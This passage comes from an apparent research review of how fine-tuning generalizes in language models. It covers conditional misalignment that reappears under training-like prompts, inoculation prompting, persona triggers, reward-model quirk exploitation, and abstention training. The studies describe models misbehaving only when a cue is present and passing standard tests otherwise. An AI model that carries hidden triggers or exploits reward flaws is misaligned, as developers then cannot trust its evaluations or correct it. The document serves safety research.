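A second experiment makes the looser explanation less likely. The model received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor needless code blocks, a flaw not among the original 52. When asked about a different article, about solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. During training, it became more likely to exploit newly reported quirks of reward models than similar quirks attributed to other entities. An association among the original flaws can't explain this result, so it is some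 of the best evidence that models can learn a rule that extends to new triggers.

### Teaching a pair of behaviors and training one

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, invented stories instead of relying on those a model knew from pretraining. For each of three fictitious characters, they generated 1,000 documents describing two behaviors and mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training a model on these documents, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behavior.

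The untrained companion behavior then appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions where it could appear, across the three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. It never appeared after training on the documents alone or on the first behavior alone. Hahm and colleagues also trained Qwen on similar behaviors, such as loving eagles instead of owls or explaining science like a schoolteacher. The companion behavior appeared in 0% to 10% of responses after this training, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the right behavior.

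They ran three variations with Qwen. In one, they replaced the second stage of training with a system prompt asking for the first behavior. In another, they trained the second behavior and tested for the first. In the third, they added documents linking the second behavior to a third and then trained only the first. The table shows how often the behavior they tested for appeared.

| First and second behaviors | Second, after prompting for first | First, after training second | Third, after training first |
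|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls; loves acacia trees | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Interested in quantum mechanics; wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 97% | 71% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck; discourages human friendships | 45% | 0% | 64% |

The prompting result is the most directly relevant to triggers. A harmless instruction to take an interest in quantum mechanics led the model to express a wish to conquer humanity, although no training example had paired such an instruction with that response.

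But the documents described the pairings outright, so the model didn't have to discover them. The instructions for generating the owl documents also called for statements that those who prefer another animal prefer another tree. This may be partly why training on eagles rarely brought out the love of acacias. The model did have to infer that the character's description now applied to the assistant. In the formula, the documents supplied P(behavior | prompt, z) and the later training supplied P(z | data).

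The formula also suggests why the last pairing worked in only one direction. The answers that discouraged friendships were in an ordinary voice, which is evidence that the speaker isn't Ducky. Hahm and colleagues offer a similar explanation but didn't test it.

The third behavior required more inference. For the owl lover, it was a preference for Gumi, a city in South Korea. Some documents linked owls with acacias and others linked acacias with Gumi, but none linked owls with Gumi. The model still named Gumi as its favorite city every time after training only on owls, so it must have connected the two links. This is far higher than the 9% that Berglund and colleagues found when models had to combine two documents, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

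Loving owls is no reason to love acacias, so a model that learns to link the two may be treating a coincidence as a rule. According to *Generalization or Hallucination?*, the same ability to associate concepts produces both correct generalizations and false conclusions from new facts, depending on whether the concepts are causally related.

### How much fine-tuning has to learn

The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning often identifies something the model already knows about and leaves existing knowledge to supply the consequences. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for this inside Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the network and leaves its original weights alone. In several tasks, the additions at a single layer did nearly the same thing at every token they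 checked:

h′ = h + v

where h is the model's internal activity and v is a vector pointing in a fixed direction. Adding such a vector is known as steering. Training a vector directly, without LoRA, worked as well or better on the tasks where fine-tuning had succeeded. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reports that a single steering vector can reproduce a fine-tuned behavior.

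One task trained the model to choose the safer of two options without labeling either as safe. The words most closely aligned with the resulting vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues propose that the base model already represents a concept such as caution and uses it in many ways, so moving the model toward that concept changes its behavior well beyond the training task. The evidence is weaker for the tasks with hidden cities and functions. Their vectors didn't correspond to readable words and were very unlike the difference between the model's activity on a real name and on its code name.

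A constant vector might seem unable to produce a trigger, since it makes the same change to every input. But Wang and colleagues also trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when a certain trigger was in the prompt and safe options otherwise, and it did so almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Their explanation involves attention, in which the model compares a query computed from the current token with a key computed from each earlier token. Adding v changes the match with an earlier token by roughly

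(W × v) · k

where W is the matrix that turns activity into queries and k is the earlier token's key. If this is large only for tokens in the trigger, the same addition has a large effect when the trigger is present and little effect when it isn't. When they restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working, although they call this evidence preliminary.

If fine-tuning relies on what the model already represents, the same examples should teach different rules to models with different representations. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 very small models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities.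 The four cities in each example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

On new examples of this kind, the median accuracy was 89%. On examples that mixed the two groups, which fine-tuning had never included, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Their pretraining losses were within about 5% of each other. So some models learned a more general rule than others from the same examples. In a separate version of the setup, supplying the cities' true coordinates throughout training raised accuracy on the mixed examples from 17% to 90%.

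Fine-tuning doesn't always teach a model the concept a person would expect, either. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favorite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. The answers of both copies to nine political questions moved away from the original model's, but in similar ways and without a clear partisan lean. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

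### The same facts in a prompt

Another way to judge how well fine-tuning teaches rules is to compare it with giving a model the same information in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one dataset, fictional celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she directed. The test gave a description and asked for the name, with three wrong names as alternatives. The model got nearly every answer right when the facts were in the prompt and almost none right after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it preferred names from another part of the data, where names had also come after descriptions.

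A learner that kept its probabilities consistent wouldn't make this mistake. By Bayes' rule,

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

Suppose there are a million equally likely names, and the description follows each with a probability of one in a billion. If training raises that probability to 90% for one name, the probability of that name given the description should rise from one in a million to 99.9%. In practice, fine-tuning raised the probability of the description given the name, but the reverse probability did not rise accordingly. So the formulas used here for inferring a hidden z describe an ideal learner, and a fine-tuned network may fall well short of that.

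The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was smaller in some other tests. One dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words so that pretraining couldn't help. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals there, perhaps because related facts in the data also supported them. Prompting was still better at reversals and at combining two facts, but it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the training data.

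Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They put the facts in a prompt, had a model write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then came close to prompting on the celebrity test and beat it on parts of the nonsense-word test.

Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with fine-tuning beating prompting on all five of their tasks. They used an older model, gave it at most 200 examples in the prompt but thousands in fine-tuning, and chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. Their tasks also differ from Lampinen and colleagues' in what the model had to learn. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect a code name to it, whereas Lampinen and colleagues designed their data to avoid what models already knew.

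Fine-tuning therefore seems better at finding a familiar concept that fits many examples than at drawing new conclusions from unfamiliar facts. The couplings are only a partial exception, because their documents restated each link hundreds of times, and the owl documents stated it in both directions. If this is right, a model trained to refuse requests about bombs and poisons may well also refuse requests about a weapon missing from the data, since it already has a concept of weapons. It is less likely to infer an arbitrary company policy from examples and apply it to new cases.

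## Whether a behavior stays in its training context or spreads

If a developer trains a habit under only one system prompt, the data are equally consistent with a habit limited to that prompt and one that applies under every prompt. The four views disagree about which a model will learn, and developers have seen both outcomes when they didn't want them. OpenAI rewarded a playful style under one personality setting, and part of that style appeared in ordinary conversations. In other experiments, researchers trained models on harmful examples without intending any trigger, and the models linked the harmful behavior to incidental features of those examples.

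### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a reward meant to encourage this personality also favored metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI compared, the reward scored outputs that mentioned these creatures higher than outputs for the same task that didn't.

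The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the personality only after GPT-5.4, when Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The habit was still highly concentrated, although a third of the mentions went to users who hadn't chosen the personality. Some of that concentration may not come from the reward, since a prompt asking for playful language probably produces more mentions of goblins even without it.

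Only outputs written under the Nerdy prompt were rewarded, yet as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The pretraining view implies this result if training makes a response more common by the same factor in every context. For example, suppose mentions start at 1 in 100 responses under the Nerdy prompt and 1 in 10,000 elsewhere (invented numbers). A tenfold rise brings them to 10 in 100 and 10 in 10,000, so the habit has spread beyond the prompt but is still 100 times as common under it.

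OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favored playful outputs, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. Some of its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made these mentions even more likely. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the company found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other overused words. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

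This loop makes the case harder to interpret. If a reused output appears in the training data without the Nerdy prompt, a model that then mentions goblins in ordinary contexts is copying its training data. Only the rise during the rewarded training is evidence that a behavior can spread beyond its context by itself. OpenAI doesn't say how much each process contributed, or whether the reused examples kept their prompts. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so its coding tool needed an instruction to suppress the goblins.

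Earlier training can also widen the effect of later training. Zhao and colleagues first taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again under other prompts and measured how narrowly the later behavior kept to its training prompt. When the later training also taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, as expected in a model that already mentioned them everywhere. The drop from 20.7 to 7.4 when the later training taught sycophancy is more telling, because the earlier training had taught a different behavior.

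### Why the same training can do either

The earlier toy model of surface cues can be extended to a whole context. Let

log-odds of the behavior = b + c × x

where x is how strongly the model registers the training context, and is zero everywhere else. Suppose b starts at −6, which makes the behavior very rare, and c starts at zero. All the examples come from the training context, and training stops when the log-odds there reach 2, or a rate of 88%. Raising b would achieve this, and so would raising c. Gradient descent raises both, but it raises c by x times as much as b. Since c is then multiplied by x, the context accounts for x² times as much of the increase as the general tendency does.

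| How strongly the context registers (x) | Rate in the training context | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.2% |

The three models fit their training data equally well. Real networks are far more complicated, but the toy result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that behaviors spread less when the training prompt moves the model further from its default persona.

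Ordinary examples from outside the context should lower b again and raise c to compensate. Zhao and colleagues did something like this by mixing the model's own ordinary responses, written without a system prompt, into its goblin training. This confined the goblins to the training prompt about as well as their penalty for changing the model's default responses did. That is a good outcome for a harmless habit that belongs to one personality, but it could be a bad one for a harmful behavior, because a developer who tests the model only outside the training context will think the behavior has gone.

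### Harm that returns with the training context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that after each of three common remedies for emergent misalignment, models passed the standard tests but could still misbehave when the prompt resembled the training data.

One remedy is dilution, which means mixing the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. For a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, the rate was 4.3%.

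They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Without a system prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When they added a system prompt that asked for each answer in the form of a Python string, the rates at 90% insecure code rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With that prompt, reducing insecure code to 20% of the data lowered the rate only slightly for GPT-4o, to 22.3%, and to 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

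Context affected how often the model gave misaligned answers even without a remedy. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the usual questions and 65% when the prompts suggested coding. They propose that fine-tuning produces an unconditional tendency (b in the toy model) and a conditional one (c), and that the remedies mostly reduce the unconditional one.

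Another remedy is to train on good examples afterward, though the evidence that this leaves a hidden problem is much weaker. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times their rate without it. That is about ten answers in total, from three training runs with 800 answers each. The untouched model gave none, so the effect is probably real, but later training reduced misalignment far more than dilution did.

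A more realistic case suggests that later training can also leave much of a behavior in place in contexts it didn't cover. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, studied a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat for reward. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

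### Prompts that excuse the behavior

Developers can also keep the bad responses but change the requests to make the behavior acceptable. The teaching requests in the insecure-code experiment did this and largely prevented broad misalignment, either by suggesting a helpful character or by tying what the model learned to teaching contexts.

To distinguish between these explanations, Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on the teaching data and asked them unrelated questions, wrapped in text about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. The text included a statement that the answer wouldn't intentionally contain errors. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%, while versions trained on secure code stayed near zero. This supports the explanation based on context. But the rate was only 0.3% in GPT-4o, the model that produced the original result, so the character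 explanation may still be right for that model.

Inoculation prompting is a more systematic version of the same remedy. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that requests or explains the bad behavior, then removes it afterward. The idea is that if the prompt already accounts for the behavior, training should change less of what the model does without the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude.

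In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several kinds of bad advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Misaligned answers averaged 1.2% without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. The training prompt is an explicit request for malice, so the 48.1% rate isn't very surprising. A result from Dubiński and colleagues is more worrying. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the same prompt, and it also gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

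A behavior trained under one prompt can also be triggered by a prompt that says the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless details from Hitler's biography, along with ordinary examples, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without this prompt said they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked for their name in the answer format of the biographical examples. When models were trained with the prompt and tested without a system prompt, the rate was at most 1% in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When the training prompt was instead about well-known people of the 20th century, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

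How far a behavior spreads can also depend on which model wrote the training responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time under the same prompt, and never under similar or opposite prompts. When Qwen3-32B had written them, the rate under the training prompt was 21.6%. This may be because a model has less to learn from responses it would already give under that prompt. Training on a model's own responses did not have this advantage for every model.

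In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning cut the rate under the restored prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same responses with the reasoning deleted still cut it to 6.3%, so most of the drop can't have come from the written reasoning.

### How much of the effect comes from the excuse

These prompts may work for a simpler reason. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes an argument by Riché and Warncke that any fixed training prompt can make a trait conditional on that prompt, even if the prompt doesn't describe the trait. If so, the model may rarely misbehave after the prompt is removed only because the testing context differs from the training context.

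To test whether the excuse itself matters, researchers can train another copy of the model under an equally constant but irrelevant prompt, such as a remark about the weather. If misbehavior falls just as much, the excuse's content made no difference. Researchers should also check that the model keeps wanted traits. An excuse for insecure code shouldn't weaken a habit of citing sources learned from the same data, but a model that ties everything it learns to the prompt would lose both when the prompt is removed.

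Several results suggest that the trigger depends on the form of the prompt as well as its meaning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested one version of inoculation with six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. In all the setups with harmful advice, prompts built like the training prompt brought back the trait most. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that prompts that negated an invented marker often still triggered misbehavior. But English synonyms for the marker often triggered it too, so the trigger wasn't only the exact string.

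A trigger would be less dangerous if users couldn't type it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares English labels with a specially trained token. When users typed the English label, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after standard inoculation in the main comparisons, and at most 8% after inoculation with the token. Without a label, misbehavior was about equally common after both methods.

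Kwon and colleagues investigated why some prompts work as triggers. They measured how similar a prompt's text was to the training prompt, and how similar the model's internal activity was to its average activity on the training examples. In Qwen 7B, the rank correlation with misaligned answers was 0.67 for text similarity and 0.89 for activity similarity. For a model trained to write in capitals, the figures were −0.24 and 0.90, so prompts worded more like the training prompt were not more likely to bring back the capitals.

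The comparison somewhat favors internal activity, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where it gave the best correlation. They also measured it in the fine-tuned model just before the response began, when it may already reflect the response the model is about to give. If the model is about to produce capitals, that could therefore be why the prompt resembles the training context internally, rather than a result of the resemblance. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem because they measured their distance before the behavior existed.

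### Containment without good examples

Dilution adds examples of good behavior outside the harmful context, and these might teach a model to separate the two contexts. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) left out these examples and trained three models only on harmful advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to answer between start and end tags. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions after training, without and with that instruction.

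| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% → 22.8% | 16.3% → 40.0% | 2.5% → 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% → 13.0% | 13.8% → 21.3% | 1.3% → 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% → 12.2% | 6.3% → 32.5% | 2.5% → 26.3% |

Adding harmless medical examples without the tags made little difference, with rates of 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. So models can learn a boundary from harmful examples alone, although nothing in those examples rules out misbehaving everywhere. However, these models had already been through assistant training, which must have included many good answers to requests without tags, so good examples were missing only from the fine-tuning.

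Containment was clearly weaker for financial advice. Saxena suggests this is because ideas such as risk and investment appear in so much general knowledge, but didn't test that explanation. The toy model doesn't explain the difference, since the instruction about tags was the same for all three subjects.

Saxena also argues that the models responded to the trigger's meaning rather than its wording. Two rewordings of the tag instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the original. Another model was trained on requests to begin with "it looks like a duck". That phrase produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, and "it quacks like a duck" produced them 23.8% of the time. These results rule out a trigger that needs the exact sentence. But both rewordings of the tag instruction kept the words "start" and "end", and every variation on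 the other phrase kept "duck", so a model that relied on those words would give much the same results. Asking the second model to begin with "it looks like a goose", or to describe a duck without naming it, would be more informative.

Harmless behaviors can also stay in their training context. Hewitt and colleagues found that models trained on poetry could still write ordinary biographies. They also examined a model trained only on grade-school math problems, comparing each new request with the training requests and each response with the training responses. The model answered requests much like the math problems in the style and notation of the training data. It answered most other requests in ordinary prose, but still ended with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions did.

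One round of training had therefore produced a habit that mostly stayed in its context and another that spread. A worked calculation is an unlikely answer to a question about place names, so the base model may have suppressed that style, whereas a hash sign at the end doesn't conflict with the answer before it. The behavior spread even further in the chess-trained models, which answered nearly every request with a game of chess. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. This resembles the effect of stock openings on false refusals.

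### Equal reward, different behavior elsewhere

A model that behaves well in training can still behave in different ways elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that shows this. They taught Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers correctly when the question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B. Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model chose each name about half the time.

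They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. Since the questions were identical, the model could still answer those labeled B, but it had adopted the persona of Alice, who refuses them.

Here reward at least distinguished the two characters. It can't do even that when several policies (ways of behaving) do equally well in training. Suppose the model follows policy i with weight wᵢ, and policy i earns an average reward rᵢ. Barzdukas and colleagues set wᵢ in proportion to e^ηᵢ and let training adjust the η values to raise the average reward R. Each then changes at the rate

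dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

For two policies with the same reward r, the ratio of their weights changes according to

d/dt log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) × (r − R)

As long as two policies earn the same above-average reward, the one that was more common at the start becomes more common relative to the other.

A second experiment fits this result. The researchers labeled questions with years and taught the model three policies, which were to answer questions up to 2024 (80% of examples), 2025 (15%) or 2026 (5%) and refuse later ones. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to 2025 questions, which should have rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. But the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, so the ratio of the 2025 policy to the 2026 policy rose from about 3 to 1 to more than 4 to 1. The two policies differed only on questions labeled 2026, so a developer watching accuracy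 on 2025 questions couldn't have seen the difference.

The researchers deliberately put these policies into the model and named them to make them visible, so the experiments don't show how often such policies arise naturally. But the same pattern appeared when two different sets of questions replaced the labels A and B.

### What the four views predict

The pretraining view fits the goblin result well, because it predicts the nearly equal proportional rise with and without the Nerdy prompt. It fits Saxena's tag results poorly. An instruction about tags presumably had no link to bad medical advice before fine-tuning, so a common factor should have raised misaligned answers about equally with and without the instruction. The view also implies that the spread of a behavior shouldn't depend much on the prompt a developer trains it under, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments it did.

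Surface cues explain the tags, the Python strings and the prompts with opposite meanings much better. But the Nerdy prompt was as constant as a training cue can be, and goblins still became more common in responses without it. Cues also explain when a model misbehaves better than they explain what it does. For example, a shared fishing cue doesn't by itself explain why training on poisoned fish recipes would lead a model to make bad suggestions to a bored traveler on a fishing trip.

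The character view predicts that breadth, since someone who poisons recipes would probably give other harmful advice too. It also predicts that an excuse in the prompt will reduce the spread, which it often does. It explains the harmless triggers less well, because a request for truth gives the model no reason to act like a villain. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", with a cue selecting which character appears. This fits their results well, but it drops the claim that the character sets the scope of the behavior. The cue would set the scope, and the character would determine only what the model does when the cue is present.

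The fish recipes give the rule view some support, because the data did contain a consistent rule and the model extended it to maritime questions outside the data. But general associations between fish and the sea could have the same effect. A model that had understood "adopt an unexpected character" as the condition for its behavior should also have stopped when told never to adopt one.

### Experiments that could decide between them

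A simple experiment is missing from the goblin case. Researchers would reward two copies of a model for favoring creatures, but only under a playful prompt. One copy would then train on its own outputs with the prompt removed, and the other on the same outputs without any mention of creatures. Testing both copies before and after this second stage would show how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much from reused data.

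Separating cues from characters requires a training prompt whose words and meaning can vary independently. Several copies of a model could learn bad medical advice under the prompt "You are a pharmacist who guesses", and then answer general questions under these prompts:

| Test prompt | If a cue sets the trigger | If a character does |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a pharmacist who never guesses" | Often misaligned | Rarely misaligned |
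| "You are a doctor who can't be bothered to check" | Rarely misaligned | Often misaligned |

The pretraining view instead predicts that the odds of a misaligned answer will rise by about the same factor under both prompts, whatever the odds were before fine-tuning. Other copies of the model should train under a meaningless session number that shifts the model's internal activity by the same amount as the pharmacist prompt. If the behavior stays just as narrow under the number, a prompt can contain it without giving the model a character.

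Testing the rule view requires more than a single fixed prompt, which gives a model no rule to discover. The training data could pair bad medical advice with session numbers ending in 2, 4 or 6, and good advice with numbers ending in 1, 3 or 5. The test would then use numbers ending in 8 and 9, which the model did not see in fine-tuning. The model knows from pretraining which numbers are even, but it has not learned there to connect even numbers with bad medical advice, and no familiar character gives bad advice only in even-numbered sessions. The experiment would need many training runs, with the roles of odd and even numbers reversed in half of them. More bad advice after 8 than after 9, and the opposite in the reversed runs, would be good evidence that the model had inferred a rule.

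## Caveats and "I don't know", where the trigger lies inside the model

In the cases so far, a developer could point to the intended trigger somewhere in the input, such as a dangerous request or a system prompt. The trigger for "I don't know" is the model's own lack of knowledge, which no training text can show. If two models are asked who won a 1931 chess tournament, one should answer because it knows the winner, while the other should decline because it doesn't.

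Training a model on another model's abstentions can therefore teach it the wrong boundary. Suppose model A can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, model B can answer 700, and 500 of these are the same. A answers its 600 and abstains on the other 400. If a developer trains B on A's responses, 200 of the 400 "I don't know" examples teach B to abstain on questions it can answer. A's answers to the 100 questions that only A can answer teach B to respond where it should abstain.

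A model should also abstain when a question has no answer or leaves out something essential. In these cases the trigger is in the text of the prompt, as it is for a refusal.

### Whether ignorance can act as a trigger

A model can use its ignorance as a trigger only if something inside it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They sampled 12 answers to each trivia question from the base model and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned one copy to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions. They trained another copy on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for questions chosen without regard to familiarity.

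On new questions, the first copy abstained more often as the questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. So the number of abstentions in the data mattered less than whether they were on questions this particular model couldn't answer.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. When a question was familiar to the model, the correct answer was equally likely to be A, B, C or D, but when it was unfamiliar, the answer was always B or C. On new questions, the model's predictions shifted toward B and C as the questions became less familiar. Choosing B or C doesn't express doubt, so fine-tuning had linked an arbitrary response to unfamiliarity itself.

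Their explanation is that training can't easily teach a model the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can still lower the loss by teaching one guess for all of them:

blind guess = the distribution P that minimizes Σ loss(P, response)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mixture of responses in those examples. If they all say "I don't know", the model learns to abstain. If they contain correct answers that the model doesn't know, it learns to produce something that looks like an answer.

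These results show that an internal trigger is possible, but they don't show exactly what it is. Obscure questions are hard for most models, so the first copy may have learned to recognize obscure questions in general rather than gaps in its own knowledge. Telling these apart would require two models that know different things.

### Sorting questions by what the model gets right

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way to build abstention data, which is to test the model before training it. The developer asks the model every question in a training set and compares its answers with the answer key. Questions the model gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, the developer keeps the correct answer in both sets and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. In a variant that several later studies use, "I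 don't know" replaces the answers in the uncertain set. The developer then fine-tunes the model on both sets.

The labels now fit the model, but one attempt is a poor measure of what it knows, because it may guess correctly or fail through a formatting mistake. Later methods therefore sample more answers per question. *REIN* (2026) takes 16 and treats a question as beyond the model's knowledge only if all of them are wrong. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 256 for their comparison version of R-Tuning.

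The meaning of "knowing" depends on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and a model is right on each with probability p, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of being right on each attempt | Labeled unknown after 1 attempt | After 16 | After 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 19% | about 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 85% | 8% |

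With 256 attempts, a question the model gets right once in a hundred tries will usually count as known, and the model will learn to answer it. *REIN* acknowledges that its boundary depends on the current model, the number of samples and how they are drawn.

Another remedy is to drop the doubtful cases. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They kept only the quarter of the questions the probe was most confident about. Their reliability score rewards answering questions the original model got right and abstaining on those it got wrong. On the trivia questions used for training and testing, their method scored 77.1 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 74.4 for R-Tuning, and 77.6 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 75.0. On three other datasets the gains were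 at most about 6 points. Mislabeled borderline questions therefore seem to be a real but fairly small part of the problem.

R-Tuning works much less well when the kind of question changes. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) applied it to Llama 3 8B using ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. It worked well on ParaRel itself, but the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science exam questions. The model was now declining many questions it had been able to answer. Ignorance can't have been the only trigger, because fine-tuning on ParaRel is unlikely to have made the model forget so much trivia.

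An and Xu's own method ties the training signal more closely to the model's behavior. It samples ten answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and rewards the model for saying "sure" when its answer belongs to a group of at least five and "unsure" otherwise. A second reward, for correct answers, discourages the model from consistently giving the same wrong answer. After this training on ParaRel, Llama 3 8B still answered 61.7% of the trivia questions correctly.

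Much of that improvement came from replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. An and Xu tested both methods on the same data, which was based on how much the model's answers varied. Accuracy on the trivia questions was 24.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 47.3% after reinforcement learning. The rest of the improvement came from the reward for each answer's own level of agreement.

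### At what probability a model should answer

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a list of questions the model can't answer, because the model attempts each question and its mistakes show what it doesn't know. The reward depends on whether the model was right, was wrong or gave no answer.

The rewards determine when answering is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and most tests reward guessing in this way.

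Wei and colleagues instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is above zero when p is more than 50%. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rule that lets the developer choose any threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, an error costs τ and an abstention earns 0. The average reward for answering is

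p × (1 − τ) − (1 − p) × τ = p − τ

so the model should answer when p is greater than τ. With τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85.

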